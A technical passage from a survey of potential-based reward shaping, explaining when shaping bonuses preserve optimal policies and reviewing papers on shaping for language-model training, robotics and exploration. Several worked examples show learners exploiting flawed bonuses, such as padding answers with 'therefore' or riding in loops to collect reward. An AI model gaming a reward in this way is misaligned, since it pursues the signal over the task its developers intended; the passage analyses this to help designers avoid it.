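Parr describes the mistake of omitting γ from the shaping formula, which is the case γ_F = 1. A developer of language models could easily make the opposite mistake by training with γ = 1 and copying a formula that uses γ_F = 0.99. Shaping then subtracts 0.01 times the potential of the text so far at each token. If the potential stays near 0.5 for 1,000 tokens, the total penalty is about 5 points, compared with perhaps 1 point for a correct answer. This would strongly encourage short answers, and setting the terminal potential to zero would not fix it, because the penalty builds up with each token.

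*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies shaping rewards generated by language models. It acknowledges that its rewards carry no guarantee because they do not enforce the discount correction, and it warns that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes.

### Why the ending decides everything in text

In text generation, each action only appends a token to the state, as *From r to Q* (2024) defines it. Only one sequence of tokens therefore leads from a prompt to any given partial answer, or prefix. The following deduction uses only this fact.

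With γ = 1, any per-token bonus can be written as a difference in potential. The prompt has a potential of 0, and each prefix has a potential equal to the sum of the bonuses given so far. This sum is a single number because only one path leads to each prefix. The change in potential from one prefix to the next is then the bonus for the new token. The bicycle bonus can't be written this way because the bicycle can reach position 2 directly or after any number of loops, with a different total each time.

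The potential form alone therefore does not guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policy in text generation. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0.01 for every "therefore" and 1 for a correct answer. A model that is right 60% of the time and writes the word 50 times per answer receives 1.1 on average, more than a model that is always right and never uses it. The bonus has the potential form, but its terminal potential is 0.5 for the first model's answers and 0 for the second's. The developer could restore the guarantee by subtracting the accumulated bonus when the answer ends.

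This result holds however the end state is described. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the end-of-text token leads to an absorbing state with no further reward. If all answers share one such state, that state has only one potential, so any potential-based reward is safe with γ = 1. But many paths lead to that state, so the "therefore" bonus no longer has the potential form. If each finished text is its own end state, the bonus has that form, but the endings have different potentials. Either way, a developer has to check the total of the bonuses for a finished answer.

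*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a terminal potential equal to the outcome reward. The reward model scores the finished answer, and its attention weights indicate how much it relied on each token. The method divides the score among the tokens according to these weights and adds the full score at the end, so the total reward for every answer is twice its score, which is the case k = 1. The paper's proof relies on the 1999 theorem, with the potential of a prefix equal to the final score times the sum of the shares so far. Strictly, this potential is not a function of the prefix, because the final score depends on how the model completes the answer. Doubling every score still preserves the ranking of answers.

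*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each prefix with the reward model and gives each token the change in score as its reward. These rewards replace the outcome reward and add up to the final score minus the score of the bare prompt. This is equivalent to keeping the outcome reward and adding a potential-based reward with a terminal potential of zero. Both methods preserve the ranking of answers to the same prompt, but in the paper's question-answering experiments, its own method beat training on the outcome reward alone, while the attention-based method did worse than that baseline.

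### A length potential that ends at zero

In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how much of an answer remains to be written. Its target is −(1 − γˡ), where l is the number of tokens left. With γ = 0.997, this is about −0.95 when 1,000 tokens remain and −0.26 when 100 remain. In an appendix, they propose using the estimate as a potential, set to 0 at the end-of-text token. A token that brings the answer closer to its end then earns a higher shaping reward, but the discounted sum of these rewards is −Φ(s₀) for every answer to the same prompt, so short answers gain no overall advantage. A direct reward for brevity would change the objective.

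The proposal is theoretical, since Zhang, Yang and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with it. They require a frozen potential and the same discount factor in shaping and training. The second requirement matters because most developers train language models with γ = 1. They can still use a potential learned with γ = 0.997, but the shaping formula must then be Φ(s') − Φ(s). If they put 0.997 into the formula too, the mismatch adds 0.003 times the size of the potential to the reward at each token. With accurate estimates, that comes to about 2 points for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 5 points for one of 2,000. A potential meant to signal progress towards the end would thus reward long answers.

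### A reasoning bonus that does not

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, state an invariance theorem for a bonus whose terminal potential is not zero. They trained a Thinking Reward Model to judge whether a chain of reasoning is efficient, coherent and valid, using 103,000 pairs of chains that had all reached the right answer. When they then trained language models with GRPO, a wrong answer earned 0 and a correct one earned

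0.8 + 0.2q,

where q is the quality score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. According to the theorem, this reward has the same set of optimal policies as a reward of 1 for every correct answer.

The proof in the paper's Appendix A defines the potential of a partial chain as its quality score if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The prompt has a score of 0, so with γ = 1 the shaping rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The appendix presents this as a convenience, because nobody has to score the intermediate text. But the sum is also the terminal potential, which differs between correct answers. The proof then repeats the 1999 algebra, which subtracts each state's potential from its value, without treating the final state separately. The final state's value has to stay at 0, because no reward follows it. The potential is also not a function of the state, because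 a partial chain does not determine whether the final answer will be correct.

Two correct solutions with q = 0.9 and q = 0.3 give a counterexample. If every correct answer earns 1, a model can write either solution, or any mixture of the two, and still be optimal. With the bonus, the solutions earn 0.98 and 0.86, so a model that ever writes the second is no longer optimal. The bonus can also reverse the ranking of two imperfect models. A model that is right 90% of the time, with q = 0.2 for its correct solutions, earns 0.756 on average, while one that is right 80% of the time, with q = 0.9, earns 0.784.

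Restricting the bonus to correct answers limits the damage. A wrong answer earns 0 however elegant its reasoning, and a correct one earns at least 0.8. If some policy can answer a prompt correctly every time, the best policy with the bonus does so too, so one direction of the theorem still holds. For imperfect models, the average reward is between 0.8 and 1 times the success rate, so a model can outrank another only if its success rate is more than 80% of the other's. When every answer in a group is wrong, the rewards are all zero, and the model does not learn to write wrong answers in a better style.

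Compared with training on correctness alone, the bonus raised the average score on maths benchmarks from 32.5% to 35.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 44.0% to 46.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 20.4% to 24.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The bonus had an effect because it was not policy-invariant and changed the objective to favour better reasoning among correct answers. With a terminal potential of zero, the bonuses for each answer would have added up to zero, and GRPO, which used only the total for each answer, would have trained as if there were no bonus. Zhang, Li and colleagues also report that the reasoning improved, but this evidence is weaker because the judge was DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also labelled the training pairs.

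## Choosing a potential and predicting its effect on learning speed

A potential that is zero at every ending cannot change which policy is best, so a designer is free to choose it for speed alone. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended approximating the optimal value function V∗. As Klassen notes, setting Φ = V∗ makes the optimal value of every state zero, because shaping subtracts Φ(s) from V∗(s). The average shaped reward for an action is then

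E[R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s') − V∗(s)] = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s),

which is zero for the best action and negative for every other. In the bicycle task, V∗ is 97, 98, 99 and 100 at the four positions and 0 at the goal. A move right from position 1 earns −1 + 98 − 97 = 0, the final move earns 100 + 0 − 100 = 0, and a move left from position 2 earns −1 + 97 − 98 = −2. The immediate reward now reveals the best action, so the reward horizon that Laud and DeJong defined shrinks to 1.

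The learner still has to try the actions, because it cannot know in advance which action values are zero (*Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, 2019). If transitions are random, it also has to try each action several times, because the zero is only an average. Laud and DeJong calculate that the number of trials needed to tell two policies apart grows with the square of the ratio of the noise in their returns to the gap between their means. A potential that makes feedback immediate but very noisy may therefore save few trials.

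### Distance and subgoals

In practice, Φ is a rough estimate of V∗. Ng, Harada and Russell tested such estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step earned −1, with γ = 1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an attempt to approach the goal gained about 0.8 squares on average. They therefore estimated the value of a state as

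Φ₀(s) = −(horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal) / 0.8.

They compared learning with Φ₀, with 0.5Φ₀ and without shaping. Away from the edges, the average immediate reward for trying to move towards or away from the goal is as follows.

| Potential | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

In the learning curves that Klassen reproduces, the learner with Φ₀ improved fastest and the learner without shaping improved slowest. The half-strength potential also helped, although it was only about half the true values.

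In a second experiment, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. With n subgoals reached and an estimated t steps for the whole task, the potential was

Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The 0.5 places the learner halfway to its next subgoal. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. It is constant between flags, so it does not indicate where the next one is. This potential also sped up learning, and a more finely tuned estimate sped it up more.

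### Potentials as initial values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where the speed comes from. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated action values. After a move from s to s' with reward r, it changes one entry by

α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the next action a' and α is the learning rate. Wiewiora compares two learners. The first starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the base reward. The claim is that, given the same experiences, both tables change by the same amounts.

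The proof is by induction. At the start, neither table has changed. Suppose that up to some point both have changed by the same amounts D(s, a). The first learner's error, the quantity in square brackets, is then

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

Φ(s') is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions identical. The next change is therefore the same.

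For example, if the bicycle's potentials are 0, 3, 6 and 9 at positions 1 to 4, with γ = 1, α = 0.5 and Q₀ = 0, then on a move from position 2 to position 3 the shaped learner receives −1 + 3 = 2 and raises its estimate from 0 to 1. The unshaped learner's estimate starts at 3, the potential of position 2. Its target is −1 + 6 = 5, so its estimate also rises by 1, to 4.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore choose the same actions if their choices depend only on differences between action values. This is true of the greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest estimate, and of its usual variants with random exploration. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and recommends that designers with a table of discrete states start it at Φ. The equivalence requires a fixed potential, and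 Murphy notes that it holds for tables. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so a designer cannot set its initial values as easily, and shaping rewards remain useful for networks.

A potential is thus a set of initial estimates of how good each state is. In the grid world, values that start at zero are optimistic because every step gives a reward of −1, and the learner has to try many actions to correct them. Φ₀ removes most of this optimism, and 0.5Φ₀ removes about half. Starting values that are too low are more dangerous. Wiewiora cites earlier results that, in deterministic environments with a goal, a learner with optimistic values finds the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, while one whose values start too low may need exponential time.

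### A potential that leads into a dead end

A fork with two routes shows the danger. The left route leads away from the goal at first but reaches it on the second move. The right route leads to a dead end beside the goal, separated from it by a wall, and the next move ends the episode. The move into the goal earns 5, and every other move earns −1. With γ = 1, going left returns 4 and going right returns −2.

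Suppose the designer measures closeness by straight-line distance and gives the state on the left route a potential of −10. The start, the dead end and both endings have potential 0. Going left now earns −11 and then 15, which still totals 4, so left remains optimal.

Consider a Q-learner that starts with all estimates at 0, has a learning rate of 0.1, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. The first time it goes left, it reaches the goal, but the −11 lowers its estimate for left to −1.1. The 15 raises only the estimate for the second move, and it takes many more visits to affect the choice at the fork. The learner therefore goes right until that estimate falls below −1.1, then tries left again. The estimate for left is −1.94 after the second visit and −2.56 after the third. Because the estimate for right approaches −2 but never falls below it, the learner then takes the dead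 end forever, even though it has reached the goal three times.

Without the potential, the same learner tries the dead end twice and then keeps to the left route. The shaped learner eventually recovers through random exploration, but it has to go left 12 more times before the estimate rises above −2. If it picks at random between the routes in 5% of episodes, this takes about 480 episodes on average.

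### Scale and offset

Even V∗ can fail as a potential if the initial action values do not suit it. Müller and Kudenko tested it with Q-learning on a 25 × 25 grid. With action values that started at 1 or −1, the learner did not converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 led to fast progress but a slow final stretch, and a start very slightly below zero worked best. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, but its argument requires −0.01.)

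They explain this by looking at the first update. If every action value starts at q, the estimate for an action rises only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. With Φ = V∗, optimal actions earn a shaped reward of 0 and all others earn less. If q is 1, taking even an optimal action lowers its estimate, so the learner moves on to the others. If q is −1, taking a slightly suboptimal action can raise its estimate, and the learner repeats it.

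The remedy is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. A constant of b/(γ − 1) adds b to every reward except the one for reaching a terminal state. The right choice is b = (1 − γ)q − r, where r is the usual reward per step. Müller and Kudenko tried q = −1, 0 and 1 in grid tasks with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. For each q, only the b calculated for that value led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps.

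With a reward of −1 per step, the remedy caused a new problem. For γ = 0.95 and q = 0, it sets b = 1 and lowers the potential by 20. Terminal potentials stay at zero, so the last move of every episode earns an extra 20, even when a time limit ends the episode. Some runs learned quickly, but others kept returning to a spot where a time limit had once ended an episode. The bonus distorted the early updates, even though it cancels over a whole episode.

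The scale of the potential matters for a similar reason. If reaching the goal earns 1, other moves earn 0 and q is 0, potentials should lie between 0 and 1. A potential of 3 next to the goal would turn the reward for reaching it into 1 − 3 = −2, so the learner's first success would make it less likely to repeat the move that reached the goal.

Discounting can also turn small improvements into penalties. For a positive potential, a rise of δ earns a positive shaping reward only if

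δ > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ.

On a 25 × 25 grid with potentials scaled from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each step towards the goal raises Φ by 1/48, or about 0.021. With γ = 0.95, that step earns a negative shaping reward wherever Φ is above about 0.4, which includes the last part of every route. Müller and Kudenko instead use the exponential potential 32^Φ. A step then earns a positive shaping reward whenever it raises Φ by more than about 0.015, regardless of its distance from the goal.

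They also tested offsets with neural networks instead of tables. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of −1, the potential was the car's speed. The agent solved the task reliably only with offsets of b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1, which cancels the −1, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where each step of balancing a pole gives a reward of 1, the agent learned almost nothing with any positive offset tested. With offsets of zero or below, it did better than without shaping, and the exact size of the offset made little difference.

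### How much exploration a good estimate can save

These experiments show that a suitable potential speeds up learning, but not how the speedup depends on the potential's accuracy. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the speedup for a different use of the same information. Its learner has an estimate Ṽ of the value function and a factor β such that V∗(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s. The learner uses Ṽ to scale the bonuses that a standard algorithm, UCBVI, gives for rarely tried actions, and caps value estimates at βṼ(s). It does not add differences in Ṽ to the reward, as potential-based shaping does.

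The cutoff lets the learner stop exploring whole regions of the state space. Suppose β is 1.5 and an action earns nothing now and leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.2. The action can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If another action is worth 0.8, the learner soon stops taking the first one, along with visiting any states it could reach only that way. The main term in the bound on regret (the total reward lost compared with optimal behaviour) then grows with the square root of the number of remaining states, instead of all states as it does for the unshaped algorithm.

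In simulated mazes, the learner with both changes generally had the lowest regret, and most of the gain came from the cutoff. The benefit was large when the learner started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal on one side, because it could ignore the other side. The benefit was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Very large values of β also reduced it. Gupta and colleagues built Ṽ by multiplying the true V∗ by random factors, so the simulations do not show how easily a designer could obtain such an estimate. The theorem does not cover ordinary potential-based shaping, but it does show that prior knowledge can help most in tasks with large regions that a rough estimate can exclude.

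### Shaping as a baseline in policy-gradient training

Policy-gradient methods use a potential differently from Q-learning. Write Gₜ for the unshaped return from step t. With a terminal potential of zero, the later shaping rewards cancel and leave

Gₜ' = Gₜ − Φ(sₜ).

This return is the multiplier in the update, so shaping acts as a baseline, like subtracting V(s). The average update stays the same, because the contribution of Φ(s) in a state s is

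−Φ(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and the sums are over actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The potential does affect the noise. Suppose a language model completes a partial answer successfully 90% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for success. Without shaping, the multiplier is 1 or 0 and its mean square is 0.9. With Φ = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.1 or −0.9 and the mean square falls to 0.09. With a badly wrong Φ of −10, the multiplier is 11 or 10 and the mean square rises to about 119. Estimating a good potential for unfinished text is a separate problem.

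The baseline term −Φ(sₜ) gives less guidance than one might expect from a reward for progress, because it depends only on the state before the action. If two actions from the same state lead to the same final reward, they get the same multiplier, even if one raised the potential and the other lowered it. The two actions' own shaping rewards differ, but later shaping rewards cancel the difference.

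The difference matters again if the algorithm looks only a step or a few steps ahead and lets a critic estimate the rest. The one-step multiplier with shaping is

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γV̂(s') − V̂(s),

where V̂ is the critic's estimate. This is what an unshaped algorithm would compute with the critic V̂ + Φ, so shaping again supplies initial beliefs. If the critic starts near zero, an action that raises the potential becomes more likely before any success occurs. As the critic learns, V̂ approaches V − Φ and the effect of the potential disappears.

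An algorithm that gives every action the return of the whole episode gets no such benefit. In GRPO with one score per answer, subtracting the group mean removes the constant Φ(s₀), so no potential that satisfies the theorem has any effect.

### A simulated humanoid

Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) write in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that the largest benefit of potential-based shaping may be easier tuning. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds, using a policy-gradient method with a critic. They did ten training runs with each of three rewards: the base reward alone; the base reward plus direct bonuses for an upright torso, a height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs; and the base reward plus the same three quantities as potentials.

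The potentials sped up learning only marginally, but they made the results more consistent: the variance between runs was 0.95 with potentials, 1.91 with direct bonuses and 2.03 with the base reward alone. Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potentials worked across nearly the whole range, while large direct bonuses made the robot prioritise the bonus over running. The robot's average height was also closer to the target with direct bonuses (0.596 metres) than with potentials (0.639 metres).

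These runs did not quite meet the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they set it to 1 in that formula and used 0.99 elsewhere. The mismatch adds 0.01Φ(s') to the reward at every step, which is the same as rewarding the potential directly at a hundredth of full strength. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this bonus is only a tenth as strong as the potential would be as a direct reward. This may be why giving up exact invariance did so little harm.

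### Potentials from pretrained models

Designing a potential by hand requires knowledge of the task. Two projects in 2026 got this knowledge from pretrained models instead. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, gave a vision-language model a one-sentence description of a robot's goal, showed it pairs of images from training, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a scoring model on the answers and used its scores as the potential, scaled to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, with terminal potentials set to zero. They retrained the potential as new images came in, so the guarantee relies on a version of the theorem for changing potentials.

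The models were small (8 and 16 billion parameters), and their answers were often wrong. Always choosing the same position in the pair would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct preferences | Effect of the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Better than the goal reward alone |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Better than the goal reward alone |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Better than the goal reward alone |
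| Press a button | 59.4% | Better even than a hand-designed dense reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Better than the goal reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than the goal reward alone |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than the goal reward alone |

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses such scores directly as rewards. Müller and Kudenko added these rewards to the goal reward and found that this interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. Potential-based shaping avoided this problem even though the judgements it used were similarly unreliable.

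To test the effect of bad advice more systematically, they replaced the vision-language model on the door task with a program that gave correct preferences at a fixed rate, and ran 20 training runs at each rate. When fewer than 50% of preferences were correct, the robot did worse early on than with the goal reward alone, as expected from misleading initial beliefs. Learning became clearly faster from 60% upwards. But even runs with every preference reversed eventually did better than runs without shaping, perhaps because any systematic movement explores more than random movement. Some of the gain on the door and drawer tasks may therefore not come from the model's knowledge.

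*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents in two text-based simulations, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Seven pretrained models judged which of two unfinished attempts had made more progress and were right 92.5% of the time on average. To score progress numerically, Zhao and colleagues had a model turn one successful expert attempt per task into a list of milestones with increasing scores. In one task, finding a cup scores 0.10, picking it up 0.25 and carrying it to the sink 0.40. The seven models matched an attempt to the correct milestone 74.7% of the time, compared with 15–20% for random guessing.

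They then trained agents using differences in this potential and compared them with agents trained by GRPO on success alone. The success rates are averages over three runs.

| Agent | ALFWorld, GRPO | ALFWorld, with potential | ScienceWorld, GRPO | ScienceWorld, with potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

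The average gain of 5.1 percentage points is not evidence for policy-invariant shaping. Zhao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in the shaping formula and about 0.94 in the return so that intermediate potentials would not cancel. This mismatch adds about 0.42 to the return of an agent that holds a potential of 0.5 through a long episode, while a success 20 steps away adds about 0.29. They also scored each step separately, whereas the GRPO agents received one score per attempt, and they used an expert solution to build each ladder. The comparison does not separate the effects of these three changes.

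Their potential also differs from V∗ because it measures what an agent has already achieved, while V∗ measures the reward the agent can still earn. The two usually rise together, but if an agent completes four of five steps and destroys the object it needs for the fifth, a progress potential is high even though the agent can no longer succeed. Straight-line distance favours the dead end behind the wall in the same way.

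## Potentials that depend on actions, time or the policy being trained

The 1999 theorem assumes that the potential depends only on the state and stays the same throughout training. Much useful guidance does not meet these assumptions. An instructor may know which way to push a cart without knowing how promising each position is, and a potential that comes from a model changes whenever someone retrains the model. Several extensions of the theorem cover such cases, but each adds its own conditions, and one published proof was wrong.

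### Advice about actions

In 2003, Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan gave each action in each state its own potential, Φ(s, a). Their look-ahead form is

F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a),

where a' is the action the learner takes next. With a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards from this step onwards add up to −Φ(s, a), so the shaped action value is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a). Each action loses its own potential instead of a shared Φ(s), which can change the order of the actions.

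At position 2 of the bicycle task, going right is worth 98 and going left 96. Suppose an instructor recommends going right by giving it a potential of 5 and going left a potential of 0. The shaped values are 93 and 96, so a learner that picks the higher value goes left, against the advice. To prevent this, the learner has to add the potential back when it chooses, by taking the action with the largest

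Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a),

where Q′ is the shaped value. This restores 98 and 96. It also makes the advice effective from the start, because a learner whose estimates are all zero will pick the action with the highest potential.

A policy-gradient method does not choose actions by comparing values, so it has no step at which to make this correction. Look-ahead advice changes the multiplier in its gradient estimate from the return to the return minus Φ(s, a). Because this potential depends on the action, subtracting it can bias the gradient. The algorithm could add Φ(s, a) back to the multiplier, but with full returns this would cancel the advice entirely.

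The look-back form uses the previous action instead of the next one:

F = Φ(sₜ, aₜ) − γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁).

From step t onwards, these rewards add up to −γ⁻¹Φ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), provided the training program also subtracts the last action's potential when the episode ends. The previous action is already fixed, so every current action loses the same amount and the learner can choose as usual. However, the same move from the same state can now earn different rewards depending on how the learner got there, which violates the Markov assumption. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the 2003 paper supplied a theoretical framework only for the look-ahead form.

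### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential on states may change during training if the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the learner arrived at s and t' the time it arrived at s'. Along a path, the rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁, t₁) − Φ(s₀, t₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂, t₂) − Φ(s₁, t₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀, t₀).

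The same number is added on arrival at s₁ and subtracted on departure, so the two terms cancel even if the potential of s₁ has changed in between. The potentials must still be bounded, and they must be zero at the end of an episode.

The training program therefore has to store each state's potential when the learner arrives. If it instead recomputes that potential when the learner leaves, any change in between remains in the total. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the potential of every position on the bicycle's row is 2 when the bicycle arrives, drops to 0 while the bicycle is there, and returns to 2 once it leaves. With stored potentials, each move earns a shaping reward of 2 − 2 = 0, so one step right and one step back total −2 points, as in the original task. With recomputed potentials, each move earns a shaping reward of 2 − 0 = 2 on top of the base reward of −1, so the same two steps gain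 2 points, and the bicycle can repeat them forever.

Before this proof, Laud had argued that the potential must settle before the learner can. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, using potentials that never settled. In one condition, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the learner entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which on average rewarded moving away from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, learners in both conditions found the 41-step route, though they took longer than learners without shaping. They also differed from learners whose initial action values were set to the potential, because initial values cannot reflect later changes in the potential.

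A second experiment used a game in which two agents receive 10 if they coordinate, −10 if they try and fail, and 5 if they play safe. Without shaping, the agents learned the best joint policy in fewer than 10% of cases. Random potentials raised that share by changing what the agents explored. Even when Devlin and Kudenko gave the failure state a potential of 35 to 50, far more than any true reward, the agents never settled on failing. That state's potential cancelled, unlike the potentials of the endings in Grześ's game.

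Müller and Kudenko rely on this theorem when they retrain their vision-language potential. Retraining needs care when an algorithm uses replay, which means it stores transitions and trains on them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. Suppose the program stored a move from position 2 to position 3 when their potentials were 3 and 6, and retraining has since raised every potential by 10. If the program re-scores only the arrival, the shaping reward becomes 16 − 3 = 13 instead of 3. Every stored move that does not end the episode gets 10 points too many, so the agent can gain reward by riding around aimlessly. If the program re-scores both ends, the reward is 16 − 13 = 3. This is ordinary shaping with the latest potential, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although the learner's targets shift each time the potential changes.

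### The dispute over arbitrary advice

Some advice is awkward to express as a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two successive states. If the expert gives the action a potential of 1 in both states, the difference between the potentials is zero (with γ = 1) and the advice has no effect. They wanted to let the expert write any reward function R† and have the program find a suitable potential.

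Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, learns Φ(s, a) as an action value for the reward −R†, alongside the main action values. Once Φ has settled under a fixed policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

which rearranges to E[γΦ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a). The left side is the average look-ahead shaping reward, so the learner receives the expert's advice on average. Harutyunyan and colleagues also claimed that the method preserves the optimal policy. By their calculation, shaping lowers each action value by Φ₀(s, a), the potential at the start of training. If the program starts Φ at zero, there is nothing to correct.

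On the 20 × 20 grid where a direct bonus for moving right or down had trapped the learner in a loop, the method learned faster than an unshaped learner. It also did best at balancing a pole on a moving cart, reliably reaching the optimal policy after about 30 episodes.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2020) showed that the calculation is wrong. The sum of shaping rewards leaves Φ₀ only for the first action of training. For an action taken at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves the current potential Φₜ(s, a), which is no longer zero and differs between actions. Devlin and Kudenko's shaped values also contain the current potential, but theirs is the same for every action in a state.

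The two claims of 2015 are incompatible. Once Φ has converged, −Φ(s, a) is the total advice reward the learner can expect from that action onwards. The shaped value Q − Φ is then the value the action would have if the designer had added R† directly to the base reward, and adding it directly is known to be unsafe. The original experiments did not reveal the problem because none of them used bad advice.

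Behboudian and colleagues tested this method on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice, R†, that gave 1 for moving away from it. The learner failed to find the optimal policy, even with more exploration. It succeeded when they added Φₜ(s, a) to its action values to correct its choices. But even with good advice, the corrected method learned more slowly than a learner without shaping. Φ learns from −R†, so good advice makes the potential of recommended actions increasingly negative. Suppose a recommended action's potential was −0.5 when the shaping reward was computed and has since fallen to −1. Adding −1 then lowers the action's value by 0.5 too much, which discourages the learner from choosing it.

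Their replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The learner estimates Q from the base reward only, estimates Φ from −R† as before, and picks the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the optimal policy on the small grid despite the bad advice. When the advice was good, it learned faster than an unshaped learner on both grids and the cart. However, Behboudian and colleagues tuned C separately for each case, using 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice on the small grid. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good has to guess C, and the guarantee is useful only if enough training remains after ξ reaches zero.

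### Novelty bonuses

When base rewards are very rare, designers often add intrinsic motivation, a reward the learner generates for itself, usually for reaching unfamiliar states. In Random Network Distillation (RND), the bonus is the error of a neural network that learns to predict the output of another, randomly initialised network. The error is large for new states and falls as they become familiar. Such a bonus depends on everything the learner has seen, so it is not a fixed function of s, a and s'. It can also change the best policy, for example by making a screen of random noise more rewarding than the task.

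Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert the bonus by taking it all back at the end of the episode. If the bonuses F₀, F₁, … have a discounted total of U₀ and the last of N steps is step N − 1, the learner receives

−U₀/γᴺ⁻¹

in place of a bonus on that step. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is exactly −U₀. At any earlier step, the bonuses still to come will cancel, and what remains is the repayment of bonuses the learner already has. No current or later action can change that amount.

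The argument requires episodes that end and a bonus that does not depend on later actions. RND meets the second condition. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes, most bonuses for "empowerment" do not, because they measure how strongly the learner's actions influence its future states. That paper also generalises the method to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which allows the program to take back each bonus at any later time, or in instalments, as long as it takes back the whole bonus once. With a delay of one step, the reward is

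Fₜ − γ⁻¹Fₜ₋₁,

which is the look-back form of 2003 with the novelty bonus as the potential.

In small grid worlds, both methods kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. They did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a learner rarely scores without an exploration bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the division by γᴺ⁻¹. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, a discounted bonus total of 10 leads to a final penalty of about 230,000. The penalty is correct in theory but overwhelms every other signal in training.

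Their alternative, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when it would reverse the learner's preference between actions. It needs one critic for the base reward (with estimates Q_E and V_E) and another for the bonus (V_I). For each action, it calculates

Ω = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s') − F,

the amount by which the action's combined value falls short of the state's. If the action is worse than the current policy by the base reward, but Ω is zero or negative, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the action is slightly worse overall too. If the action is at least as good by the base reward, but Ω is positive, ADOPS raises the bonus by Ω.

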